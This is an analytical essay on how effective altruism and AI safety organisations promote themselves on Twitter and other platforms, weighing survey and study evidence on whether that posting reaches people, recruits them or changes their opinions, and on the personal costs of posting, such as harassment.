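# Social media promotion by effective altruism and AI safety, and whether it changes minds

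## The movements, the platforms and what counts as changing minds

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, describes it in *What is effective altruism?* as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out where limited resources do the most good, and then acting on the answer. The term dates from 2012, when staff of Giving What We Can and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and wanted a name for their work. CEA still runs the movement's main conferences.

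Some effective altruists also hold a view called longtermism. They think that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, and that improving their prospects is among the most important things anyone can do because there may be very many of them. Longtermists therefore worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them worry most about advanced AI.

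AI safety is the field that tries to stop advanced AI from causing that kind of harm. Its technical side, alignment research, looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and its policy side works on laws and company rules. Many people work on AI safety without caring about EA, but the two are closely linked. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), EA brought a lot of people and money into early AI safety research, and the two share donors and conference stages. Both also do a lot of field-building, which is work that increases the number, skill or connections of people working on a problem.

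CEA's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, explains that extra effort tends to go furthest on neglected problems, and these are almost by definition problems that most people find odd. A movement that picks its causes this way starts with few allies. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated from a 2025 survey of about 5,600 American adults that only 1% to 2% had a real idea of what effective altruism is. People who believe they have found a neglected problem can work on it themselves or spend the time persuading others to help, a trade-off that opens *How valuable is movement growth?*. AI safety advocates have a further reason to seek attention, since governments can restrict AI companies and elected politicians listen to voters. Social media is a cheap way to seek both attention and help.

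### What posting is for

A post can serve four different goals, and success at one of them says little about the others.

The simplest goal is to reach the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) carried the idea that AI might destroy humanity from specialist blogs to the New York Times bestseller list. The outstanding case on X (called Twitter until July 2023) is the resignation post that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a critique of the movement's publicity, cites the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes as a failure. It complains that the account speaks mostly to habitual Twitter users and constantly calls AI models "shoggoths" (monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories) without explaining the word, so newcomers get very little from it.

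Other people post to gain access to influential people. In February 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of their Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then the two had turned from research towards public outreach and had written a book for general readers, though nobody has shown that the outreach led to the meeting. Reaching influential people can also backfire. According to Transformer, Bostrom's book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, so some of the most powerful people who took the warning seriously responded by building the technology.

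Recruiting is a narrower aim, because a few of the right people may be enough. John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. He now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people. But recruits use their own judgement, which may not suit the organisation that hires them. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Large audiences also don't reliably turn into participants. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

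Changing opinion is the hardest of the four to document. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports one small success. A CEA employee wrote an April Fools' post mocking people who are plainly effective altruists but deny it. A job candidate later told the employee that she had avoided anything that would put EA on her CV, but after reading the post she decided she was wrong and applied to CEA. This is a single anecdote, told to a prospective employer, but it is about as complete a record of a post changing a mind as one could hope for. The same document reports that CEA's social media following grew by 15% in 2025, but that its chief executive thought it unlikely that CEA's efforts had made a measurable difference to what the public knew or felt about EA.

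### Fidelity against reach

CEA's leaders were wary of mass publicity for years, and Kerry Vaughan, who worked there, gave the reasons in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017). Fidelity is how much of an idea's content survives when someone passes it on. Vaughan compared the spread of EA to the children's game in which a whispered sentence travels down a line and comes out as nonsense. He thought EA was hard to pass on mainly because it consists of many connected and qualified ideas, and most channels have no room for the qualifications.

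His main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had written a philosophy paper about it. The full argument depends on things like the person's strengths and whether someone else would have done the job anyway, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Vaughan proposed judging any channel by four features:

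- breadth, or how many ideas it has room for
- depth, or how much nuance it allows
- environment, or whether people there are in a state to reconsider their views
- feedback, or whether the speaker can correct misunderstandings along the way

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four. A long private conversation does well on all four.

The claim that garbled publicity does lasting harm depends on a further argument, which Vaughan took from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt described each person by awareness (how much they know of the ideas) and inclination (how favourably they feel, or would feel, towards them). Publicity that raises awareness without raising inclination can win some followers quickly, but it also leaves a larger number of people who have met a bad version of the ideas and dismissed it. If those people are harder to win over later, the movement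 ends up smaller than it could have been. CEA's later summary, *Models of Community Building*, says that inclination is harder to shift than awareness, so the best targets are people who already lean towards the ideas and haven't yet heard of them. CEA moved its effort from mass media to books, podcasts and conferences.

Vaughan argued from an analogy and some headlines, and had no count of how many readers the headlines put off. He assumed that many people would like EA if they understood it, and some later evidence supports this. Rethink Priorities gave a short description of EA to survey respondents who had never heard of it, and 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. The same result is also evidence that a short message need not put many people off, since the description was only four sentences long and would fit in two or three tweets. But unlike someone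 posting on Twitter, the researchers could control what other people added to the message afterwards.

The design of the feeds adds to the worry. In *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, a writer who used to work on growth for technology products recalls that the rule there was to remove mental effort, so that users feel something at once and can share it easily. EA asks people to slow down and distrust their first reaction. The writer is very unsure how much lost nuance a given amount of outreach is worth, which is the question the fidelity model leaves open.

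The most direct reply is *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, by a campaigner who has advised politicians on social media. It accepts the model and agrees that conversations and books should remain the main way to spread the ideas. But it argues that if EA stays off the platforms, other people will still describe it there, and newcomers will form their opinion from a distorted version, an "almost you", that they may never compare with the original. An official account would at least add one accurate version. The evidence is the campaigner's professional experience, which deserves some weight but is hard to check.

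For AI safety, the case for mass outreach is more political. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. On the industry side, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Campaigners for a halt to AI development add that a demand like "pause AI" loses much less when people repeat it than a philosophy does.

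*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans towards talking to policymakers and experts instead. It argues that a public campaign risks splitting the issue along party lines, which would turn half the legislators into opponents. It adds that most people care about what affects their daily lives, and AI may do no visible harm until it is too late. Officials already deal with biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand. The paper concedes that climate activism is a good counterexample, and that AI has become political even though safety advocates did little to make it so. The second concession seems more damaging, because the case against a public campaign depends on there still being a chance to keep AI out of partisan politics. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects instead that a coalition broad enough for mass protests may end up campaigning about data centres and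 child safety and drop extinction risk.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) deliberately gave growth a low priority in 2024, as it acknowledged in *Stewardship*, but made growth central for 2025 and 2026. It now wants to make content with wider reach.

### From a post to a changed mind

For a post to change what someone does, that person has to see it, understand it, believe it, remember it and act on it. People drop out at every step. Someone may understand a warning about AI but think it silly, or agree with it and forget it within days.

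Platform statistics mostly measure the beginning of this sequence, and they do so imprecisely. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views a post adds to its count, including its author, and someone who opens it on a computer and then on a phone is counted twice. Views on other websites that embed the post aren't counted, so the figure can be too high or too low. X's definition for developers is the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, so scrolling quickly past a post counts as a view.

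X also counts reposts, quotes and bookmarks, which are small actions, and people sometimes quote posts to mock them. For videos, X can report how many different users played through each part, which shows creators where viewers stopped watching. This comes closer to measuring attention, as do the viewer-minutes that some AI safety funders use to compare YouTube channels. None of these figures measure whether anyone understood or believed the content. X also shows some figures only to the account holder, and only for posts from the previous 30 days, so a researcher who studies a post later has only the public counts.

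Measuring the later steps requires careful surveys. When Rethink Priorities showed respondents a list of terms, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The estimate of 1% to 2% comes from asking those who said they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. By that estimate, between one in twelve and one in six of the people who claim to know the term can explain it.

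### How researchers look for an effect

In a pre-post study, researchers question people, show them a message and question them again. They treat any change in the answers as the message's effect. The design is inexpensive to run, but it can easily give misleading results.

In an invented example, a hundred people are asked whether AI could cause human extinction, and 30 say yes. They watch a ten-minute video about it and answer again, and now 42 say yes. The study reports a gain of 12 points. Suppose the researchers had also recruited a second hundred people, assigned everyone to one of the two groups at random, and shown the second group a video about baking bread. In that group, the number saying yes rises from 30 to 41. Most of the first group's rise therefore had nothing to do with the AI video. Perhaps the first questionnaire set people thinking, or a frightening story about AI was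 in the news that day. The AI video's own effect is 12 minus 11, or one point, which could easily be chance in groups of a hundred.

Some of the rise may also be a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Anyone who answers a question about extinction, watches a film about it and then gets the same question again can guess what that answer is.

The second group turns the invented study into a randomised survey experiment. Participants are randomly assigned a message, so the news and the repeated questions affect both groups alike, apart from chance differences. Demand effects can remain, because only the people who watched the AI video know which answer would please the researchers. Researchers try to limit these effects by hiding the study's purpose, asking again weeks later, or measuring something that requires effort or money, such as a donation.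 The remaining weakness is that participants are paid to watch the whole message. Most of them would have scrolled past it on a feed, so a survey experiment measures belief among people whom the researchers have already got past the first step.

A field experiment uses random assignment in everyday settings. Researchers might pick at random which users to invite to follow an account, or which articles to tweet about, and then compare the outcomes over weeks or months. This method comes closest to answering the question that a movement with a social media budget faces, but it is slow and expensive. Many people ignore the invitation or the tweet, which dilutes the effects, so researchers need large samples to detect them.

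In a before-and-after poll, pollsters question a fresh sample of the population at two different times. Rethink Priorities ran one wave of its survey from July to September 2024 and another from February to April 2025, and awareness of EA did not reliably change between them. Outreach may still have worked, because a poll this size can miss a small rise. With two simple random samples of 5,600 people, a rise from 1.5% would have to reach nearly half a percentage point to stand out from chance. Half a point of American adults is more than a million people, so a campaign could teach half a million Americans what effective altruism is without the poll detecting it. When a poll does detect a change, it doesn't identify the cause. Over the same months, awareness of OpenAI rose by 7 points to 62%. Rethink Priorities attributed this to the popularity of ChatGPT, which is surely most of the explanation,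 but the poll could not separate that from the effect of a year of headlines about the company.

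## Effective altruism on Twitter: what was posted and whom it brought in

Effective altruism developed on blogs and forums. When the annual survey of its members began in 2014, 39% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. By 2024, fewer than 10% said so. People who arrived through LessWrong had usually read a long post followed by a page of corrections, which is close to what the fidelity model recommends. Twitter posts were much shorter, with a limit of 140 characters until 2017 and 280 after that.

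Effective altruists disagreed about whether to use Twitter. In one exchange on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, a member suggested that more of them should tweet, because Twitter had room for more "ruthless" promotion that might make the ideas popular. Another replied that Twitter users don't represent the general population, and that winning popularity there meant a deal with the devil. The first member agreed that nobody should be toxic or unfair, but pointed to Julia Galef, who hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist then at Vox, as people who tweeted about EA accurately and politely. A loose circle of Vox writers, economists and self-described neoliberals was also already discussing EA on Twitter, and might benefit from hearing from people who knew it better.

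The objection about representativeness is a good one if the aim is to move public opinion, but it matters much less if the aim is to reach Vox writers and economists.

### What the organisations posted

In December 2022, Stan Pinsent looked for Facebook, Twitter and Instagram accounts belonging to 79 organisations on a list of EA-related groups. He reported in *A Study of EA Orgs' Social Media* (2023) that 87% had an account on at least one of the three platforms, but only 58% of those had posted in the previous week.

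Every animal advocacy group had more followers on Facebook than on Twitter, while five of eight longtermist groups had more on Twitter. Only one longtermist group used Instagram. The three biggest accounts in each category held 96% of followers in animal advocacy and 78% in longtermism, compared with 55% in global health and 56% among organisations that serve the movement itself. Pinsent tentatively suggested that Twitter is more valuable to organisations whose expected audience is "more EA". If he is right, the accounts that did best on Twitter may have reached mostly people already in the movement.

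He also found that groups which had posted more recently tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.39, or 0.52 when he excluded groups that hadn't posted for two months). The causation could run either way, since an organisation with a large audience has more reason to post. Follower counts are also a weak measure of attention because, as one reader of the study pointed out, people lose interest in a page without unfollowing it.

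His most interesting finding was that some well-known organisations with large followings had gone quiet:

| Organisation | Days since last Facebook post | Days since last tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | 120 | 3 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 180 | 11 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 180 | 60 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 630 | 600 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 690 | 60 |

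Pinsent counted back from 12 December 2022 and rounded the longer gaps to the nearest 30 days. By that count, CEA had last posted on Facebook around June, so it posted nothing there in August 2022, when one of its founders published the movement's most heavily publicised book. It had last tweeted around the middle of October. The scandal over FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was the movement's best-known donor, doesn't explain why CEA went quiet. FTX collapsed in November, and nobody outside the company knew about its troubles when CEA stopped posting.

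Pinsent suggested three possible reasons. Organisations may have feared that social media would make their message crude, longtermist research is easy to misrepresent and sometimes dangerous to publicise, and groups with billionaire funders don't need many small donors. Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, later said that nobody at CEA had worked mainly on communications until he arrived in September 2022, and that other events then took up his attention. Hashim was in a better position to know, but the explanations could both be true, because an organisation that distrusts mass publicity is likely to be slow to hire someone to do it.

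Pinsent followed this with *EA orgs have very different Twitter personalities* (2023), for which he read the ten latest original tweets from each of six accounts as of 16 January 2023. Two of the accounts belonged to organisations working on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other dangerous technologies. The others belonged to Giving What We Can, the farm animal charity The Humane League, the blindness charity Sightsavers, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving.

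None of the 60 tweets mentioned effective altruism, touched on theory or philosophy, ran a poll or asked readers for their opinions. Most were a couple of carefully written sentences with a link. Retweets made up 70% of the Cambridge centre's output, and its own tweets mostly advertised its staff's work. Open Philanthropy tweeted about once a week, nearly always to advertise a job. Giving What We Can posted a lot about people who had taken its pledge and little about what their donations achieved. The Humane League's tweets had plenty of anger, hope and emojis, and Pinsent remarked that the other tweets looked cerebral by comparison.

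Sixty tweets is a small sample. If one in twenty tweets from these accounts had mentioned EA, a random sample of 60 would still have contained no mentions about 5% of the time, so mentions were probably rarer than that. But the sample was not random. Pinsent picked the accounts by hand, some of the tweets came from the Christmas holidays, and many of Sightsavers' ten promoted a single film. Sightsavers also has little reason to advertise a philosophical movement. The others may have been avoiding the name two months after FTX collapsed, but Pinsent had no earlier sample for comparison. Someone could have followed all six accounts for weeks without learning that effective altruism existed. Such accounts can still bring charities donors, but they won't raise awareness of EA in a survey.

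### People with accounts, and the people they reached

Grace Adams, who ran marketing at Giving What We Can, replied to Pinsent that her own tweets about effective giving got a lot more engagement than the organisation's. Her personal account had about 1,000 followers and the organisation's had about 12,000. She thought people prefer dealing with other people to dealing with organisations, and wondered whether charities should ask their staff to tweet instead of spending money on a branded account. Pinsent had also noticed that prominent individuals often appeared in his feed and organisations didn't. He expected some staff to resist because they kept their accounts private or disliked the platform.

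Adams's experience fits the contrast with Galef and Piper, who answered critics from outside the movement and wrote more briefly and flippantly than they did elsewhere, but it is only one person's impression. Her followers probably also included friends and colleagues keen to support her, so more engagement may not mean that she reached anyone new.

Individuals also find it easier to meet people on Twitter. A reply appears in the notifications of the person it answers and under the original post, where that person's followers can read it. A thread links several tweets, so an argument can run to a few hundred words, although readers drop out along the way. When the Cambridge centre split a message over two tweets, far fewer people saw the second. Direct messages are private, and many journalists accept them from strangers. Someone with no credentials can therefore put a point to a professor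 or a columnist without an introduction.

Nathan Young, who has written advice for effective altruists on using social media, credited Twitter with several close friends, two job offers and an interview with the economist Bryan Caplan. He had never worked for an EA organisation and had about 3,000 followers, which he reckoned put him in the movement's top 100. He described the platform as a ladder on which everyone hopes someone further up will respond to their ideas, as he hoped the columnist Matt Yglesias would and Yglesias hoped Joe Biden would. Young was proud of a public disagreement with the economist Glen Weyl, which he thought went well partly because the two had already talked four or five times.

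Two better-known cases involve much more powerful people. In August 2022 Elon Musk, who had over 100 million followers, shared a tweet about William MacAskill's new book and called it "a close match for my philosophy". In November 2022, days after FTX failed, Piper sent its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a direct message on Twitter. He answered at length and largely agreed when she asked whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. She published the conversation in Vox, which hurt the movement's reputation.

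Both cases followed earlier contact, so neither shows Twitter creating a relationship. Musk had spoken at an EA conference in 2015, and Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried a few months before. Young's job offers are less dramatic, but they are better evidence that someone without connections can benefit from tweeting. None of these contacts was with a government official. An EA Forum commenter with 130,000 Twitter followers believed that Twitter had become a major way to influence regulators and politicians on AI risk, but gave no examples.

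### Rules of thumb and a complaint about video

Young's advice was that effective altruists who enjoy social media should post more, because the risk from a small account is low. He summarised the risk in a formula:

reputational impact on EA = account size × attachedness to EA × legibility × content of the post

Attachedness means how clearly the account presents itself as part of the movement, and legibility means how easy the post is to understand. Because the terms are multiplied, a foolish tweet does almost no harm if any one of them is close to zero. Young thought that someone with fewer than 500 followers would find it hard to do much good or much damage. The formula applies to benefit as well as harm, so the features that make a small account safe also make it ineffective. It leaves out the chance that a much larger account will quote the tweet to mock it, which would make the author's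 follower count irrelevant. Young addressed this situation elsewhere, advising people to stop replying when a big account uses their answers as material for more attacks.

He also told people to admit mistakes, ask a friend before posting anything doubtful, and show that they like the person they are disagreeing with. He thought correcting strangers was overrated, because changing someone's mind usually takes a relationship. He advised against talking about "EA" at all, and said people should instead mention that they gave to a charity or went to a reading group, which outsiders can understand. The 60 tweets that didn't mention effective altruism fit this advice.

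One reader had sometimes spent a couple of hours tweeting to almost no response, and asked how to justify the time. Young replied that it depends on the goal, since someone who wants to meet particular people can just message them, and someone who wants to lead a conversation about their work may need only a few tweets a day. He did not think people should set aside working time for tweeting.

Another Forum contributor argued that EA's emphasis on text was wrong because young people get their news from video, where EA was barely present. CEA, one of the movement's two main recruiting organisations, had about 23,000 followers on Twitter and 9,000 on YouTube, with no Instagram or TikTok account. The other, 80,000 Hours, had 26,000 on Twitter, 32,000 on Facebook, 5,000 on Instagram and 223 on TikTok. CEA's tweets rarely reached 15 likes, and recent YouTube videos from both organisations got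 fewer than 1,000 views. The contributor recommended posting short clips often, cutting podcasts into extracts and making longer explanatory videos.

Some of the people who replied had already tried posting video. The *80,000 Hours Podcast* had put out some full video episodes and about 60 extracts, and one reply said that engagement was middling and didn't grow much. Someone else had tried TikTok the year before and decided it was probably not the best use of their time. These efforts were modest, and other podcasts did much better with video, so EA could still find an audience there, though posting clips is not enough. Disdain for influencers may also have been a barrier. One commenter admitted to sharing this disdain with older effective altruists, and to assuming that only superficial people spend their days on such apps, but pointed out that TikTok has a billion users and that plenty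 of them must be clever.

The former technology worker who thinks social media feeds reward feeling that takes no effort would say that the videos might succeed for the wrong reasons. The writer argues that an EA idea goes viral only after someone has compressed it into a provocative soundbite, and that the tweet then attracts people who want an argument, not people who want to decide carefully where to donate. The writer proposed having specialist communicators translate the research. The video enthusiasts could accept that, but the two sides would still disagree over whether any translation short enough for TikTok would still be EA.

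### How members say they found the movement

The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs, is the best evidence on whom the posting brought in. Members report where they first heard of effective altruism and what was important in getting them involved.

In the 2024 wave, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of EA from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Podcasts were the first source for 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women, and videos other than TED talks for 2% of men and 0.4% of women. The researchers didn't single out Twitter as a source, but they did note that Facebook had mattered more in the early years and had since declined.

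An earlier wave, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, allows a rough estimate for social media. Of the 1,912 people who answered the question, 16.3% named a personal contact and 12.8% named 80,000 Hours. Of the 167 who wrote in an answer under "Other", roughly 20% mentioned social media. That is about 33 people, or less than 2% of everyone who answered, though it leaves out anyone who ticked the separate box for Facebook. Seventeen of the written answers mentioned YouTube, and nine of those named two French channels. In AI safety, the YouTuber Robert Miles has been a route into the field. Podcasts had a much larger share, 15.2% of the people who got involved in 2020, and most of those people named Sam Harris's podcast. Harris, a popular writer on philosophy and religion, had interviewed MacAskill for well over an hour, so his listeners had heard the ideas at some length.

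The next wave, Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, had a similar ranking, with 22.6% for personal contacts and 13.5% for 80,000 Hours. The people who found 80,000 Hours had mostly been searching the web for something like "ethical careers". For 2024, Rethink Priorities classified 1,196 answers by whether anyone in the movement had been trying to reach the person. In 31% of cases someone had, for instance with an advertisement or a talk. In 24% the person came across something effective altruists had made. In the remaining 45% outreach played no part, and usually a friend had mentioned EA.

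At face value, this suggests that Twitter has recruited very few people, but the categories overlap, so the answers depend on which step in a chain of events people remember. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss looked at 30 people who had named Facebook and explained what happened. Seven described a personal contact, such as a friend sharing something on their wall, and four described an advertisement. Presumably some people who named a friend could as easily have named the platform where the friend posted. Sleegers and Moss similarly noted that some people who remember a search, a video or a social media post may have clicked on an ad.

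The sample is also self-selected, so an organisation that advertises the survey heavily will look like a better recruiter than one that doesn't. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours. When the researchers excluded them, the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. That overcorrects, because people who found EA through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to find the survey there, so the true figure is probably between the two.

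Asking where people first heard of EA also misses what kept them interested. In the 2019 survey, only 2.5% of respondents had first heard of EA from Giving What We Can, but 25% said the organization was important in getting them involved. Twitter could in principle do the same by keeping people in touch with ideas they first met elsewhere. In the same survey, 21% called the online EA community important, but that category would also include Facebook groups and the EA Forum. Personal contact was the clearest marker of commitment in 2024, when 61% of highly engaged members called it important, compared with 27% of less engaged members.

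The EA Survey also misses people who wrote off the movement, for example after reading a bad tweet about earning to give in 2016, so it can't test the claim that low-fidelity publicity drives people away. It can test whether mass outreach brings in large numbers of half-committed people, and Moss found little sign of that. Most routes into the movement produced highly engaged members roughly in proportion to the number of people they brought in. The outlets most like mass media, such as Vox's Future Perfect section, where Piper wrote, had recruited almost nobody.

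### The book, the collapse and the public

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, an argument for longtermism written for general readers, in August 2022. Besides Musk's tweet, the publicity included a *TIME* cover and a long *New Yorker* profile called "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism".

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to give his earnings away, had talked about EA constantly, and had set up a fund that gave large grants to longtermist projects. It emerged that FTX had used its customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm. MacAskill posted a long Twitter thread saying he was outraged if there had been deception. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

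Rethink Priorities had a baseline from April 2022, before the book came out, when it surveyed 6,130 American adults about EA. It repeated the survey several times afterwards. The permissive estimate counts respondents whose explanations of the term probably reflect real knowledge, and the stringent estimate counts only those whose explanations clearly do.

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Permissive estimate | Stringent estimate |
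|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (before the book and FTX) | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

These figures don't show that the scandal made Americans forget about effective altruism. The 2022 figures come from *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, whose researchers suspected that even the stringent estimate was too high. They later added checks against people looking up the term while answering. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, which reported the October 2023 figures, took its title from a YouGov poll in which 22% said they were familiar with EA. The paper's researchers thought that result exceptionally unlikely to be true because YouGov had not asked anyone to explain the term. They saw no sign of a dramatic rise in awareness, though they could have missed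 a small one.

MacAskill gained no more recognition than his movement. In April 2022, 2.1% of respondents said they had heard of him. Jamie E and Moss's *Wave 2 of Pulse* found that by 2025 his recognition was around 1% to 2%, similar to that of a person the researchers had made up, while 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried. In the 2024 EA Survey, the book was not among the four that people most often named as their introduction to EA. *Doing Good Better*, which MacAskill published in 2015, came top. Three people named the *New Yorker* profile, and another three had first heard of EA from articles about FTX.

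*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), in which Ben West, who worked at CEA, collected the early evidence on opinion, mainly concluded that most people outside the movement had not followed the story. Rethink Priorities had interviewed students on American campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, while the collapse was still in the news. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. West thought that EA's associations with the technology industry and with earning to give were more likely than FTX to put people off.

 

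A commenter named Jason pointed out that asking where someone first heard of EA, or what it means, won't identify people who already knew about it and now think less of it. Asking people what concerns they had would have been more direct. Vaidehi Agarwalla asked about the groups EA recruits from, such as Bay Area technology workers and machine learning researchers, whose opinion of EA might have fallen much further than the general public's. Nobody had surveyed these groups, and West acknowledged hearing that people in policy were unusually alarmed.

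Later surveys support Jason's suspicion. Among Americans with a real idea of what EA is, Jamie E and Moss found that those who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who hadn't. In Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the 2024 wave of the same survey, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained EA. All nine felt negatively about EA, and they made up more than half of the small group who did. News of FTX didn't necessarily change their minds, because some of them may have known EA only as the thing that Bankman-Fried believed in.

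Opinion of EA stayed favourable among people who know what it is. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of people who passed the stringent awareness test were positive about EA and 38% were negative. In 2025, between 65% and 70% of those aware of it were positive, depending on the test. The apparent improvement is not reliable because these groups are small (1% of a sample of 5,600 is about 56 people).

Few people outside the movement were listening to its leaders, but members were, and the damage among them was much clearer. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities asked members how satisfied they were with EA and how satisfied they had been before the collapse. Of the 951 who answered both questions, 43% gave a lower score for the present, 53% gave the same score and 4% gave a higher one. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Michael Plant, a philosopher in the movement,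 blamed the way the leaders had communicated. He thought they should have said publicly and quickly what needed to change, but several stopped talking and cited legal reasons.

### Since 2025

Of the organisations that had gone quiet in Pinsent's table, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CEA are now trying to reach a wider public.

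80,000 Hours has moved furthest from the model of an institutional Twitter account. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well, and it now makes long YouTube videos about AI. This shift could affect EA more than any change in how CEA tweets, since 80,000 Hours has been the largest organisational source of new members. One of its staff guessed that its contribution to EA's growth would fall at least slightly. David Moss of Rethink Priorities expected the share of members who first hear of EA from 80,000 Hours to drop by less than 30% by the next survey, because so many find its website through search.

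After Rethink Priorities published survey estimates that few Americans had heard of effective altruism, a Dutch group commissioned research to see whether the same was true in the Netherlands. Before it had the results, the group moved some of its resources from deepening the involvement of people it already knew to reaching people who had never heard of effective altruism.

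## Harassment, anxiety and lost concentration: what posting costs

Nathan Young's formula for the risk of a tweet counts only the damage to effective altruism's reputation, but the person tweeting can suffer too. LessWrong users argued about this in June 2024, after a user called Bird Concept encouraged them to go on Twitter. In *Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse*, Bird Concept suggested that the AI discussion there was still small enough for a modest number of sensible people to improve it. These people could answer bad arguments with good ones and sign up for Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts.

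The most forceful reply advised people not to use Twitter at all. The commenter argued that it draws users into a fast cycle of seeking approval. People who read tweets regularly, the commenter said, begin to think in short, vague, status-obsessed tweets and to see disagreements as fights between sides. The commenter thought alignment researchers had the most to lose because their work depends on careful thinking.

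Someone answered that few LessWrong readers are alignment researchers, and that many of the others are on Twitter anyway or have time to spare. Ordinary readers had never had many ways to help with AI safety, this person said, and posting was a small one. The critic replied that Twitter would damage anyone's habits of thought, however much time they had, and that influence there was very unlikely to be worth the damage. Another defender thought people could avoid it by writing at length, keeping most of their social life elsewhere and staying polite when their opponents were nasty. A reader who had blocked Twitter for more than half of the previous two years was less hopeful, having commonly returned to find respected thinkers arguing with people who had chosen their views for political reasons.

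As a compromise, one commenter suggested thinking and writing offline and using Twitter only to post links to finished work, perhaps from a dedicated account. The critic agreed that this was less bad because it removes the rapid back-and-forth. But it also removes much of the benefit, since Young got his friends and job offers by talking to people.

The commenters were describing themselves and people they had watched, and one reader asked the critic for more detail or a source. People who enjoy quick arguments may also be more likely to join Twitter, so muddled thinking there doesn't show that Twitter caused it. An experiment could pay randomly chosen researchers to stay off Twitter for six months and compare their work with that of colleagues who stayed on. Nobody seems to have tried this with alignment researchers.

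### What harassed researchers report

The evidence on abuse is better, though it mostly comes from other fields. For *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), Doerfler, Forte and colleagues interviewed 17 people whom strangers or coworkers had harassed over their work. Most were academics, and a few were journalists or activists. The team found them through personal contacts, news reports and websites that list academics to complain about them. The interviews can't show how common harassment is, because the team looked specifically for victims. Doerfler and colleagues think only a small fraction of researchers ever experience it.

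Doerfler and colleagues sorted the harassers by motive. Some harassers, such as criminals and extremists, feel threatened by research about them and want it to stop. They usually act in private and care little about who the researcher is. The FBI had warned three of the interviewees about threats to their lives. Ideological harassers think the research is immoral, or that the researcher should not be a professor, and they try to discredit the person or get them fired. Performative harassers join in for fun or to impress other harassers. They rarely know much about the research and tend to attack the researcher's race, sex or sexuality. Doerfler and colleagues did not speak to any harassers, so the motives are what the victims inferred, often from what harassers had told them.

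On Twitter, harassment usually began when a prominent commentator, politician or media outlet accused the researcher of something, and followers piled on without anyone having to organise them. Having few followers did not protect the researcher. Nine interviewees had been through a pile-on started by someone who objected to their work or politics. All nine had faced instigators on the right, and two had also faced instigators on the left. Six interviewees described instigators who seemed to want web traffic, listeners or votes.

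Several people cried during their interviews. Some had replaced their accounts and devices or moved home. One computer scientist gave up sensitive projects after harassment from the forum 4chan, although the paper that provoked it was among their most cited. One professor had seen excellent doctoral students quit, and another had a grant application rejected partly because it contained no plan for keeping graduate students safe.

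Many of the universities had no procedure for dealing with harassment. Three interviewees said that administrators or heads of department had harassed or discriminated against them, and another seven were dismayed by how their organisations responded. One university used a woman's work for publicity but gave her too little help when she was frightened. Lawyers at another wouldn't give a professor even general advice about libel. Some press offices did help, by preparing academics for hostile interviews or answering reporters for them.

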